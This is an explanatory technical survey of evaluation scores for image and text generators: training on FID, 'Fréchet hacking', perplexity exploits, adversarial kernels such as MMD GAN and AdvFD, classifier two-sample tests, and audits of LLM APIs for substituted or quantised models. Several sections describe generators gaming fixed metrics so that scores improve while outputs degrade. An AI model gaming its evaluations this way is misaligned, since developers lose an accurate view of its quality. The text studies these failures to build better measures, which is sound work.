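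### Training on the Fréchet distance

Training on FID long seemed impractical because a reliable estimate needs tens of thousands of images, far more than a generator can learn from in one training step. In *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance*, Mathiasen and Hvilshøj (2020) made an early attempt with only 128 generated images per step. They rearranged the matrix calculation so that computing FID took 0.23 seconds instead of 12.

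They then added FID to the training of three generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator is trained to produce outputs that a second network, the discriminator, classifies as real. On CIFAR-10, the extra term lowered the validation FID of one of them, SNGAN, from 21.81 to 11.48. The other two GANs, trained on different datasets, also improved.

To see how optimising for FID changes images, Mathiasen and Hvilshøj fine-tuned a fourth GAN, BigGAN, on FID alone. The training repaired some faults. A bird without a beak gained something like a beak, and a headless dog gained a head. But some dogs ended up with two heads. The mean embedding reflects roughly how often heads appear in the whole collection, and FID may not register whether two of them belong to the same dog.

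The discriminator seems to have limited unrealistic artefacts. When Mathiasen and Hvilshøj removed it from SNGAN after 1,000 steps and continued training on FID alone, the generator began to produce them. Glow, which has no discriminator, also produced them when they trained it partly on FID.

Yang and colleagues made the method practical at a larger scale. At each step, the generator produces 1,024 new images, and the software computes the Fréchet distance from a much larger pool that also includes earlier images. Gradients pass back to the generator only through the new images, which limits the computation needed.

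- **Queue.** The software stores the embeddings of the most recent images, for example the last 50,000. At each step it adds the new embeddings, drops the oldest, and computes the mean and covariance of the whole queue.
- **Running average.** The software stores only the average embedding and the average products of pairs of coordinates, from which the covariance follows. At each step it replaces both with β × (old average) + (1 − β) × (average over the new images). With β = 0.999, the weight of any batch halves about every 700 steps.

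Pool size made a large difference. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned pMF-B, a small generator with an FID of 3.31, on Inception embeddings. With the current batch alone, FID rose to 3.84. It fell to 0.89 with a queue of 50,000 and to 0.81 with the running average. The largest models reached 0.72.

A queue of 500,000 images held too many from outdated versions of the generator. FID still improved, to 1.22, but the average ratio over six encoders rose from 13.70 to 17.67, further from the score of 1 that real photographs get.

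The training also converted slow generators into fast ones. JiT-L normally passes an image through its network 200 times. With a single pass, its FID was 292 before fine-tuning on Inception embeddings and 0.77 after.

Yang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning of pMF-B with other encoders. Each row of the table shows a different training target, and bold marks the ratios for the encoders used in training.

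| Trained on | Inception | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.98 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 |
| Inception | **0.48** | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.14 | **2.11** | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 |
| SigLIP2 | 4.60 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | **3.61** | 10.84 |
| Inception, MAE and SigLIP2 | **0.56** | 0.85 | 4.65 | **2.36** | **6.94** | 9.81 |

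Training on Inception improved the ratio for every encoder, so optimising one measure can improve others too. But the Inception ratio fell by 76 per cent and the CLIP ratio by only 10 per cent. Training on SigLIP2 more than halved the CLIP ratio but more than doubled the Inception ratio, equivalent to a rise in FID from 3.31 to 7.71. Yang and colleagues nevertheless judged that the models trained on newer encoders produced objects with better structure than the model trained on Inception.

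The fine-tuned generators that people preferred to the originals had all trained on Inception, MAE and SigLIP2 together. The votes therefore don't show how people would rate the models with an FID of 0.72, which had trained on Inception alone. The largest pMF model had an FID of 0.72 and an average ratio of 4.86 when it trained on Inception alone. When it trained on all three encoders, its FID was slightly worse at 0.77, but its average ratio was lower at 1.89.

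### Fréchet hacking

If a generator is trained for long enough to reduce the Fréchet distance under one encoder, that distance may keep falling while the images, or the distances under other encoders, stop improving or get worse. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this *Fréchet hacking* in *AdvFD*. When they fine-tuned the generator JiT-B on Inception embeddings, the Inception ratio improved by 29.4 per cent between steps 50,000 and 75,000, while the CLIP ratio worsened by 8.5 per cent.

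In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues froze pMF-B and learned one noise pattern to add to all its images, choosing it only to lower FID. FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56, although the noise was clearly visible. This is stronger evidence of damage than the CLIP ratio, because the two sets of images differ only in the added noise. It also goes further than the scrambled Muse pictures, where random damage happened to lower FID.

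Yang and colleagues had already deliberately produced an extreme case by multiplying the learning rate by 100 and training pMF-B on scores that use Inception. One of these was the Inception Score, which is high when Inception classifies each image confidently and the images cover many classes. The model reached an Inception Score of 660, compared with 232 for real photographs, and its FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09. But the images had unnatural colours and obvious artefacts, and the average ratio rose from 13.70 to 50.66.

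Whether training on Inception alone causes this conflict seems to depend on the generator and on how aggressive the training is. pMF-B improved under all six encoders at the normal learning rate. The same kind of training brought FID below 0.8 for the three JiT models but raised their average ratios, from 15.65 to 22.48 in the smallest model. Part of that rise may come from using fewer computing steps, since the original models use 200 passes per image and the fine-tuned ones use one.

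Training on several encoders reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For generators trained on Inception, MAE and SigLIP2, Gao and colleagues reported the average ratio over all six encoders and over the three held-out ones (ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP). The average for the three training encoders can be calculated from these two averages.

| Generator | Training encoders, before | Training encoders, after | Held-out encoders, before | Held-out encoders, after |
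|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 16.2 | 2.6 | 15.1 | 8.5 |
| JiT-L | 11.2 | 1.0 | 10.3 | 5.5 |
| JiT-H | 6.3 | 0.9 | 9.1 | 4.4 |
| pMF-B | 15.6 | 2.5 | 11.8 | 4.5 |
| pMF-L | 10.6 | 1.5 | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| pMF-H | 7.7 | 1.1 | 6.1 | 2.7 |

The ratios fall by 84 to 91 per cent for the training encoders and by 44 to 64 per cent for the held-out encoders, so much of the improvement carries over. After training, JiT-H is slightly closer to the training photographs than real validation photographs are, by the average of the training encoders, but more than four times as far away by the held-out encoders. The average over all six encoders, 2.65, hides this gap because half of them were used in training.

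Held-out encoders are only a substitute for human judgement. CLIP and SigLIP2 both learned from captioned images, so training a generator against SigLIP2 may improve the CLIP ratio more than it improves the pictures.

A score on a held-out encoder can also get worse without hacking. When Gao and colleagues continued the three-encoder training of JiT-B beyond its usual length, the held-out average rose slightly, from 8.45 to 8.63. FID also rose, from 1.00 to 1.71, and the average ratio for the training encoders rose from 2.6 to 6.8. Because the training target itself got worse, this looks more like unstable training than hacking.

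### Text that a language model finds predictable

Generative perplexity, a common score for diffusion language models, is even easier to exploit. A fixed language model, usually GPT-2-large, assigns each generated text x a probability R(x). The score is the exponential of the average −log R(x) per token, and lower is better. The calculation uses no reference collection, so the score is not a distance between distributions.

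An average can't be lower than its smallest term, so the best possible generator under this score always writes the text to which GPT-2 assigns the highest probability. Suppose the scorer gives AA a probability of 1/2, AB 1/4, and BA and BB 1/8 each. A generator that reproduces these probabilities exactly averages 1.75 bits per string, or a perplexity of 2^(1.75/2) ≈ 1.83 per letter. A generator that always writes AA has a lower, and therefore better, perplexity of 2^(1/2) ≈ 1.41.

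Franca and Tong express the general case with a standard identity. For a generator G, the average of −log R(x) is

H(G) + KL(G‖R),

where the entropy H(G) measures the variety of the generator's texts and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far G is from the scorer. A generator can lower the sum by matching the scorer better or simply by becoming less varied. With MMD or the Fréchet distance, a generator that reproduces the reference distribution has the lowest possible population value, although other generators may share it. Under generative perplexity, a perfect copy of the scorer loses to a generator that repeats one text.

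Researchers usually also report word entropy to catch repetitive text. Franca and Tong built four samplers that need no training and used them to show that this helps little.

- **Independent** draws every token separately from the 64 most common ones.
- **Mirror** draws half a text from the 5,000 most common tokens and then repeats that half.
- **Periodic** is the sampler mentioned earlier that always writes the same list of 400 common tokens.
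- **Phrase bank** joins random five-token phrases from the 5,000 most common ones.

The table compares them with real web text and three trained models. The MMD here uses runs of three to five characters.

| Source | Perplexity | Word entropy | MAUVE | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 | 0.112 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.827 | 0.050 |
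| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.307 | 0.341 |
| Periodic | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 | 0.841 |
| Mirror | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.006 | 0.214 |
| Phrase bank | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.010 | 0.473 |
| Independent | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.004 | 0.588 |

All four samplers have a better perplexity than MDLM, but none of them produces coherent text. Mirror's repetition lowers its perplexity, because GPT-2 can predict much of the second half of the text from the first. If the second half were perfectly predictable, the perplexity of the whole text would be the square root of the first half's. A first half with a perplexity of about 1,660 would then give an overall score of 40.8.

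Word entropy measures variety within each text, so it can't expose Periodic, which has the highest value in the table. Measuring entropy across texts, separately at each position, would expose Periodic because it always has the same token at any given position. Mirror would still pass this check, since each position varies as much as it would if every token were independent.

Most of the distributional measures (MAUVE, the energy distance, the gradient moment and the coding divergence) ranked all four samplers below every trained model. But the MMD on character runs ranked one of the samplers, Mirror, above two trained models, CoBit-M and FMLM, on web text, and above every trained model except LangFlow on a collection of news sentences. Mirror uses common tokens at roughly their natural frequencies, so its short runs of characters resemble those of real text. A distributional measure therefore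 reliably penalises incoherent text only if its embedding reflects coherence.

Trained models can also drift towards predictable text. When Franca and Tong increased the number of sampling steps for CoBit-M and ELF-B, two of the diffusion and flow models, perplexity fell but the energy distance from real text grew. CoBit-M's texts became more like one another, and ELF-B repeated more words within each text. A developer who chose the number of steps by perplexity would pick a setting that takes the output further from real text.

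The argument about collapse applies to any score that rates outputs one at a time and averages the ratings. Franca and Tong point out that this includes language-model judges. Human ratings of single texts have the same weakness.

### Scores that compare a text with its reference

Collapse is less of a concern in translation and summarisation, because each input needs its own output and most users want only one good translation per sentence. The greater risk is that training or selection favours changes that raise the score but damage the text.

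Researchers have already found some of these changes by planting errors in text. In tests by He and colleagues, copying the whole article raised BERTScore recall, so training a summariser on recall alone would push it towards copying. A system optimised for UniEval's score could likewise learn to write that the answer is yes instead of summarising.

If a planted error raises the score, optimisation could exploit that weakness. If none does, the measure may still be exploitable, because an experimenter tests only a handful of changes, while millions can be tried during training.

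## Whether a measure that adapts to the generator solves the problem

Training a generator against one encoder improves its score under that encoder more than its score under others. Developers can train against several encoders at once, check the result with encoders not used in training, or train the encoder along with the generator so that the measure changes too. Almost all the evidence on these remedies comes from images.

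### Training on more encoders

Yang and colleagues added training encoders one at a time when they fine-tuned the small image generator pMF-B. They divided each Fréchet distance by its current value, so a 1 per cent improvement counted equally under every encoder. The table shows FID and the ratios for three encoders that none of these runs used for training. Real photographs have a ratio of 1.

| Trained on | FID | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | CLIP | Average of the three ratios |
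|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 3.31 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 23.30 | 11.79 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 10.84 | 5.93 |
| SigLIP2 and Inception | 0.89 | 0.95 | 4.99 | 13.75 | 6.56 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 0.85 | 4.65 | 9.81 | 5.10 |

Adding Inception to SigLIP2 fixed the poor FID but worsened the DINOv2 and CLIP ratios. Equal weighting favours a change that lowers the Inception distance by 2 per cent even if it raises the SigLIP2 distance by 1 per cent, and the SigLIP2 ratio rose from 3.61 to 6.83. When MAE was added as well, the average over the three other encoders was only 14 per cent better than with SigLIP2 alone.

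A measure that uses more encoders still compares a finite list of averages. The six encoders in Yang and colleagues' average ratio supply 4,868,800 means, squares and products. By the earlier counting argument, some generator that returns only about 4.9 million fixed images would match the reference exactly under all six. For Inception alone, the limit was 2.1 million. Yang and colleagues believe that some flaws in generated images go undetected by all the encoders they tested.

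Adding a training target can also make results worse. When Gao and colleagues gave JiT-B a fourth fixed target, based on a second copy of Inception, FID worsened from 1.00 to 1.62 and the average ratio over six encoders doubled to 11.02. The copy mostly repeated features already in the target, so this result doesn't show how adding a different kind of encoder would have affected the scores.

### Keeping encoders out of training

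A held-out encoder can expose Fréchet hacking, as CLIP did when JiT-B was trained on Inception. But a held-out encoder can also resemble one used in training. In the last row of the table, the ConvNeXt ratio is 0.85, better than real photographs get, while the CLIP ratio is 9.81. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network fine-tuned to classify ImageNet photographs, much like Inception, so training on Inception probably improved the ConvNeXt ratio too. CLIP is the stricter check here, and averaging the two ratios hides part of the problem.

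An encoder also stops being held out once developers use it to choose between models. If they try 100 settings and publish the one with the best CLIP ratio, they have optimised for CLIP by selection, and that ratio will overstate the gain in quality. Gao and colleagues published held-out averages for several weights of a new training term. The average was 7.34 at a weight of 0.01, 6.03 at 0.10 and 6.74 at 0.20, and their main JiT experiments used 0.10. If these results guided the choice of weight, the encoders were no longer fully held out, though with so few candidates any inflation is probably small.

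Bińkowski and colleagues used KID, one of their evaluation scores, to adjust the learning rate during training. Every 2,000 steps on most datasets, they tested whether KID had improved over the model from 20,000 steps earlier, and after three tests in a row without improvement they halved the rate. They applied the same rule to every model, so the comparison between models was still fair, but KID was no longer independent of training.

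It is safer to choose between models with one group of encoders and use a second group only once, for the final report. Human votes on the final model would add a check that doesn't depend on any encoder.

### Learning the kernel against the generator

Early moment-matching networks trained a generator to minimise MMD under a fixed kernel, on pixels or on the features of a fixed network. Li, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *MMD GAN*, replaced the fixed kernel with one that trains against the generator. The generator G minimises the largest distance that any encoder φ in a family can produce:

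min over G, max over φ: MMD²(φ(real images), φ(generated images))

The MMD uses a sum of Gaussian kernels with five fixed bandwidths. Training alternates between two updates.

1. Draw 64 real and 64 generated images and adjust the encoder to increase MMD². Repeat this several times with new images.
2. Keep the encoder fixed and adjust the generator to lower MMD².

Deep kernels chosen for statistical power also train an encoder, but the two collections they compare are fixed. Here the generated collection changes after every update, so an exploit that works against one encoder may not work against the next.

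On CIFAR-10, the learned kernel gave an Inception Score of 6.17. A fixed kernel scored 3.94 on the features of a pretrained autoencoder (a network that compresses images and reconstructs them) and 3.47 on pixels. Real photographs scored 11.95. The fixed features were weak by current standards, so the experiment doesn't show how a learned encoder compares with a strong fixed one such as DINOv2. The Inception Score is itself a fixed measure, and later work showed how to exploit it.

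**Enlarged features.** Without constraints, the encoder can increase the distance just by making its features larger. Suppose every real image has embedding 0, every generated image has embedding θ, and the Gaussian kernel has bandwidth 1. If the encoder multiplies its output by c, then

MMD² = 2 − 2exp(−c²θ²/2).

With c = 1, moving θ from 1 to 0.5 lowers MMD² from 0.79 to 0.24, which gives the generator a clear signal to move closer. With c = 10, the same move lowers MMD² by less than 0.00001. The kernel then treats almost every mismatch as complete, as the identical-string kernel does, so the generator gets almost no signal about which way to move.

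Li and colleagues prevented this by clipping every weight in the encoder to between −0.01 and 0.01, which limits how fast its output can change with the image. They proved that, under such a limit, the maximised distance changes continuously with the generator's weights. Bińkowski and colleagues instead added a penalty on the slope of f, the function that separates real from generated images. The penalty pushes the slope towards 1 at random points between real and generated images, so f is neither too steep nor too flat for the generator to learn from. Some encoders still produced features so large that rounding errors became a problem, and a further penalty on large values helped. In *On gradient regularizers for MMD GANs*, Arbel, Bińkowski and colleagues (2018) replaced the approximate slope penalty with an exact constraint and proved that the resulting loss is continuous.

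The encoder could also learn to give different images the same vector. To penalise this, Li and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct each image from its embedding. In a preliminary test without the decoder, the generator still produced satisfactory images, and they suggest that neural networks may usually learn to keep images distinct anyway. Merging may also matter less here than for a fixed encoder, because the maximum is zero only if no encoder in the family separates the two distributions. If one encoder merges two images, another can still separate them.

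The kernel also limits how far the generator can go wrong between encoder updates. In a Wasserstein GAN, the second network gives each image a number and is trained to widen the gap between the averages for real and generated images. Bińkowski and colleagues give an example in which the real data are all at 0, the generated data are at a positive value, and the network's output is the value itself. If that network stays fixed, the generator can keep improving its score by moving the generated data past 0 towards minus infinity. Under MMD with a fixed encoder, no generator can score better than a perfect copy of the real data.

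In experiments on bedroom photographs, the kernel helped most when the encoder was small. With a small encoder, MMD training reached an FID of 86, compared with 293 for a Wasserstein GAN. With a larger encoder, MMD training reached 32 and the Wasserstein GAN reached 41.

### AdvFD

AdvFD, by Gao and colleagues, applies the same idea to the Fréchet distance. It keeps the fixed targets (Inception, MAE and SigLIP2) and adds a distance computed with a trainable encoder, which starts as a copy of the pretrained Inception network.

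1. **Update the generator.** With all encoders frozen, adjust the generator to lower the three fixed distances plus a small multiple of D, 0.05 for pMF generators and 0.10 for JiT.
2. **Update the encoder.** After every second generator step, freeze the generator and adjust the trainable encoder to increase D, with a limit on the size of the gradient.

The software leaves D out for the first 1,000 steps and phases it in over the next 4,000. It estimates the mean and covariance for D with a running average that halves the weight of old images about every 70 steps instead of every 700. The weight has to fall faster when the encoder is changing, because embeddings from its earlier versions soon become outdated.

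The trainable encoder can reveal differences that the Fréchet formula misses on fixed embeddings. In the earlier example, the reference was standard normal and the generator returned −1 or 1 equally often, so the distance was zero and training stopped. If the encoder learns to square its input, every generated embedding becomes 1 while the reference embeddings still vary, so the distance becomes positive again.

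#### Why the features need whitening

Multiplying all features by c multiplies the Fréchet distance by c², so the encoder could increase the distance without detecting any new difference. AdvFD prevents this by whitening the features. It subtracts the mean μ of the real features from every feature vector and multiplies the result by Σ^(−½), where Σ is the covariance of the real features. The real features then have mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction.

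Suppose a single feature has mean 10 and standard deviation 2 for real images, and mean 11 and standard deviation 1 for generated ones. The raw distance is 1² + 1² = 2. If the encoder multiplies the feature by 100, the distance becomes 20,000. After whitening, the generated mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the distance is 0.5² + (1 − 0.5)² = 0.5, whether or not the encoder multiplies the feature by 100.

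Gao and colleagues prove that exact whitening cancels any other invertible linear change, such as stretching one direction more than another. Their software whitens only approximately, because it adds 0.001 to each variance to avoid dividing by very small numbers and uses running averages that lag behind the encoder. Without whitening, feature values grew by several orders of magnitude, FID for JiT-B rose to 10.69, and the held-out average ratio rose to 40.5.

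#### Gains and remaining gaps

The table adds AdvFD to the earlier comparison of average ratios for the training encoders and the held-out ones.

| Generator | Training encoders, fixed only | Training encoders, AdvFD | Held-out encoders, fixed only | Held-out encoders, AdvFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 2.6 | 1.8 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| JiT-L | 1.0 | 0.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| JiT-H | 0.9 | 0.7 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
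| pMF-L | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| pMF-H | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

For the JiT models, the held-out average fell by 29 to 41 per cent, about as much as the training average or more. For the two pMF models, the held-out average fell by only 6 or 7 per cent. AdvFD also leaves a large gap between the training and held-out encoders. JiT-H scores better than real photographs on the training encoders, but on the held-out encoders it is still almost three times as far from the reference as real photographs are.

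Extra computation alone doesn't explain AdvFD's gain. Training longer on the fixed targets and using the frozen copy of Inception each took as much time as AdvFD, but neither helped JiT-B.

But a trainable network is not enough by itself. When Gao and colleagues also added PatchGAN, a discriminator that judges small patches of an image, the held-out average worsened from 8.45 to 8.90. Another adversarial method, based on distillation, improved it to 6.75. That was about 70 per cent of AdvFD's gain, but the method worsened FID and the average for the training encoders.

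Gao and colleagues support their claim of better-looking images with sample pictures. They tested AdvFD only on ImageNet pictures of 256 × 256 pixels.

### What a discriminator of limited size can miss

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved a limit on every discriminator of a given size, however it trains. Consider all networks D with p adjustable parameters that map an image to a number between 0 and 1. Define the distance between P and Q as the largest gap that any of these networks produces:

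d(P, Q) = max over D of |average of D under P − average of D under Q|

If Q returns only m images drawn at random from P, each equally often, then d(P, Q) is almost certainly no more than ε as long as m is at least a constant times p·log(p/ε)/ε². The logarithm also depends on how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters.

1. For one fixed network, the average over m random images differs from the average under P by more than ε with probability at most 2exp(−2mε²).
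2. Lay a fine grid over the possible parameter settings, so that every network is close to one on the grid. The number of grid points grows exponentially with p.
3. Add up the failure probabilities over the grid. The total is tiny once mε² is large compared with p·log(p/ε).
4. Nearby parameter settings give nearly the same outputs, so the bound extends from the grid to every network.

The bound covers all parameter settings, so it still holds after the discriminator is retrained. More real images don't help either, because the limit comes from the discriminator's size. A similar argument should apply to AdvFD's encoder if its features stay bounded. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, notes that a small distance can therefore mean either that Q is close to P or that the discriminators are too weak.

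The number of images is small only compared with the exponential number that a complicated distribution might need. For a network with 10 million parameters and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is already a billion, far more than the 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet's training set. The theorem therefore doesn't show that such a network would miss a generator that repeats a thousand images, or that training would produce the generator with few outputs.

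One experiment suggests that discriminator size matters in practice. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) trained image generators against discriminators of eight sizes and estimated how many distinct images each generator produced. The estimate grew almost in proportion to discriminator size, then levelled off. The paper calls this a crude first test, and Bińkowski and colleagues point out that such estimates depend on subjectively judging which images are duplicates.

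Allowing unlimited discriminators creates the opposite problem. The Wasserstein distance allows every function whose slope is at most 1. Arora and colleagues show that for high-dimensional Gaussian data, the distance between the distribution and a sample drawn from it stays above 1 unless the sample is exponentially large, so even an exactly correct generator would look wrong on a smaller sample.

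In *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs* (2017), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues argue that the family of discriminators must be large enough to identify the true distribution but small enough that results on samples carry over to new data. They prove that even networks with a single neuron can meet the first requirement. With such a family, the distance between Arora and colleagues' repeating generator and the reference is positive but may be too small to notice.

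### Comparing scores from different dates

If the measure changes, the measured distance can rise even as the generator improves. Suppose the generator's error shrinks from 1 to 0.5 while the encoder becomes three times as sensitive to it. The squared distance then rises from 1 to 2.25. Whitening prevents the encoder from increasing the distance by enlarging all its features, but the encoder can still increase it by switching to a feature on which the generator does worse.

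Learning the encoder from samples introduces another error. Bińkowski and colleagues prove that the usual MMD² estimate is correct on average for a fixed encoder, but not as an estimate of the maximum over all encoders. An encoder trained on limited data usually falls short of the best one, so its distance on new data is too low on average. The size of this error depends on how long and how well the encoder trained, which may differ between two models evaluated with the same software.

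The learned distance can still be useful within a single training run. Li and colleagues found that it generally fell as their generated images improved. To compare generators from different dates, an evaluator can keep samples from each one and score them all with the same encoder. Previously reported scores can't be used for this comparison because they were computed with a different encoder.

### Training a fresh classifier for each comparison

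A classifier two-sample test adapts to each pair of collections but plays no role in training the generator. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the test in five steps.

1. Label the reference items 0 and the generated items 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the labels.
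4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Reject the hypothesis that the sources are the same if the accuracy is too far above 50 per cent to be chance.

When the sources are the same, accuracy on n test items varies around 1/2 with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + δ, the power at level 0.05 is about

Φ((δ√n − 0.82) / √(1/4 − δ²)).

The test set needs about 270 items for a 95 per cent chance of detection if the accuracy is 60 per cent, 1,080 if it is 55 per cent and 27,000 if it is 51 per cent. These totals include both sources but not the training set. As with tuned kernels, a larger training set leaves fewer items for the test.

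A classifier's accuracy is a poor statistic for detecting rare faults. If 1 per cent of a model's outputs are obviously bad and the rest match the reference, even a perfect classifier can only guess on the rest, so its accuracy is 50.5 per cent. Distinguishing that from the 50 per cent expected by chance takes about 108,000 test items, whereas a detector that flags each bad output needs about 300 outputs. The classifier's individual predictions are more useful than its accuracy, because an evaluator can read the outputs that the classifier most confidently labels as generated.

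Lopez-Paz and Oquab also found that a freshly trained classifier can be too sensitive. On raw pixels, their classifiers reached nearly perfect accuracy for image generators of varying quality, because even the attractive images contained faint checkerboard patterns. To get a useful ranking, they first passed the images through a fixed ResNet encoder, so the classifier could learn only from what the encoder preserved. They also suggested limiting the classifier's flexibility or measuring how quickly it learns, since two generators with the same final accuracy may differ in how hard they are to detect.

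### Evidence from text

The gains from MMD GAN, AdvFD and training on several encoders all come from image generators. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned a text-to-image model, but its outputs were still images. These training methods are harder to apply to text because a text generator chooses whole tokens. A token can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can, so the score's gradient doesn't pass directly through the chosen tokens. The gradient can be estimated instead, but the image results don't show how well that would work.

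An evaluator can already check text with a held-out encoder, because this needs no gradient. The choice of encoder would matter a lot, as it did in Franca and Tong's rankings of text generators.

Classifier tests also work on text without modification. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used one to separate research papers on different subjects, such as neuroscience and deep learning. With between 138 and 394 test items, the test detected all five differences in all 500 trials at a significance level of 0.01. However, people wrote all the papers, and vocabulary alone reveals much of a paper's subject. For example, the words that best marked papers on Bayesian inference included "markov" and "carlo". A contradiction in otherwise ordinary prose would be much harder for a classifier to learn to detect from a few hundred examples.

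## What audits of deployed language models show

Customers usually reach a large language model through a service that returns only text, so they can't see which model wrote it. A provider might cut costs by substituting a cheaper model or by quantising the one it advertises, which means storing the model's weights at lower numerical precision. An auditor can check for this by comparing the service's outputs with those of a trusted copy of the advertised model. The two sources may be nearly identical, so their outputs often differ much less than human and generated text do.

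### Three kernels for comparing completions

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao and colleagues treated this check as a two-sample test. They had each model continue sets of 25 short Wikipedia extracts in five languages, with up to 50 tokens per continuation. Their kernels score zero for completions of different prompts. For two completions of the same prompt, they compared exact match, position matching (the Hamming kernel) and a shared-substrings kernel. The shared-substrings kernel takes every possible run of tokens, multiplies its counts in the two completions, and adds up the products. All three kernels except position matching are characteristic.

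The references were five Llama and Mistral models at full 32-bit precision. The altered versions had 4-bit, 8-bit or 16-bit weights, or a watermark, which is a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text. With an average of ten completions per prompt, position matching had a median power of 77.4 per cent, the highest of any test tried.

Exact match needs identical completions, which are rare at 50 tokens. If two completions agree on each successive token with probability 0.8, they agree on all 50 with probability 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. Ten completions per prompt from each source give 4,750 pairs, so the chance of finding an identical pair is at most about 7 per cent. Position matching gets some information from every pair.

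Models differ widely around the median. This table shows the power of position matching in the same setting, with Gemma-2 added from a supplementary experiment.

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

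For Gemma-2, the position-matching test detected 8-bit weights no more often than it raised false alarms. It was also weak at detecting the change from 32-bit to 16-bit precision, where its power rose slowly with more samples while other tests reached full power. Gao and colleagues suggest that the two precisions differ in ways the test's kernel hardly captures.

### What the kernels leave out

As with the two-letter models, the position-matching kernel can't detect a change in how tokens combine if each token's frequency at each position stays the same. The kernel probably works well anyway, because changing a model's weights rarely leaves all these frequencies intact. If the change affects the probabilities of the first token, the frequencies at position 1 change. If it affects only later tokens, the frequencies change at the first affected position, unless the changes after different openings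 cancel exactly.

A kernel can also use a single feature that equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. MMD² then measures the squared gap in accuracy on each prompt. If a substitute model matched the original's accuracy on every prompt but insulted the user each time, MMD² would be zero.

Accuracy can be a weak signal that a model has changed. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on a broad multiple-choice test at its original precision and 77.8 per cent with 8-bit weights.

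Classifiers using four text encoders did no better than guessing at distinguishing original models from their 8-bit versions. Their accuracy stayed between 48 and 52 per cent, even with 10,000 training texts per version. These classifiers judged each text separately, whereas position matching compares many completions of the same prompt. Small changes in word choice may be detectable only through that comparison.

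### Audits of commercial services

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, covering four Llama models and nine companies. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit precision as legitimate, so an endpoint failed only if it differed from both references. They repeated each test on ten separate samples at a significance level of 0.01, and the endpoint failed if at least half of the tests rejected the null hypothesis.

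Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed, including all of Perplexity's. Each audit cost less than a dollar. For Llama-3 8B, the estimated distance between Perplexity's outputs and the reference was 0.03, about the same as the distance between Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Perplexity's samples looked less varied than the reference, but the test couldn't establish why.

Together.ai had disclosed that it used quantisation, yet its endpoints passed every test. A pass therefore doesn't establish that a provider left the model unchanged. (Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together.ai and disclosed this in the paper.)

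In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on three unofficial resellers of GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models. They used outputs from the official services as the reference because the weights of many of these models are not public. In 40 of 66 comparisons, the test rejected the hypothesis that the reseller's outputs matched the official ones. If all of them had matched, a test at the 0.05 level would have produced about three rejections by chance.

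The researchers also checked the test on six endpoints of their own, three of which served the wrong model. It raised false alarms in 4.7 per cent of decisions on the endpoints that served the right model and missed 18.7 per cent of the substitutions.

### When only some requests go to another model

A provider can also send some requests to the named model and others to a substitute. Replacing 20 per cent of the replies produces only 4 per cent of the MMD² of a full replacement, by the ε² rule. Cai and colleagues mixed outputs from 70-billion-parameter Llama models with outputs from their 8-bit versions. When the 8-bit versions supplied 20 per cent of the outputs, the power of position matching fell to about 0.05, its false-alarm rate.

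Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, replaced the kernel with a score for each reply.

1. Send each prompt to the service once, and generate 100 replies with the trusted copy.
2. At each position in a reply, have the trusted copy list the possible next tokens from most to least likely, and take the logarithm of the actual token's place in the list. The average over the reply is its score.
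3. Find where the service's score falls among the 100 reference scores, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and break ties at random.
4. Test whether the fractions from all the prompts spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should if the models are the same.

The rank test had an average power of 0.39 against a 4-bit version of Gemma-2 9B, compared with 0.21 for the position-matching kernel test. These averages cover all substitution shares from 0 to 100 per cent, with 100 requests to the service per test. For Llama-3.2 3B, the two tests were nearly equal, at 0.64 and 0.63. Neither averaged more than 0.16 against 8-bit versions. The rank test used 100 prompts once each, while the kernel test used ten prompts ten times each, which may explain part of the rank test's advantage.

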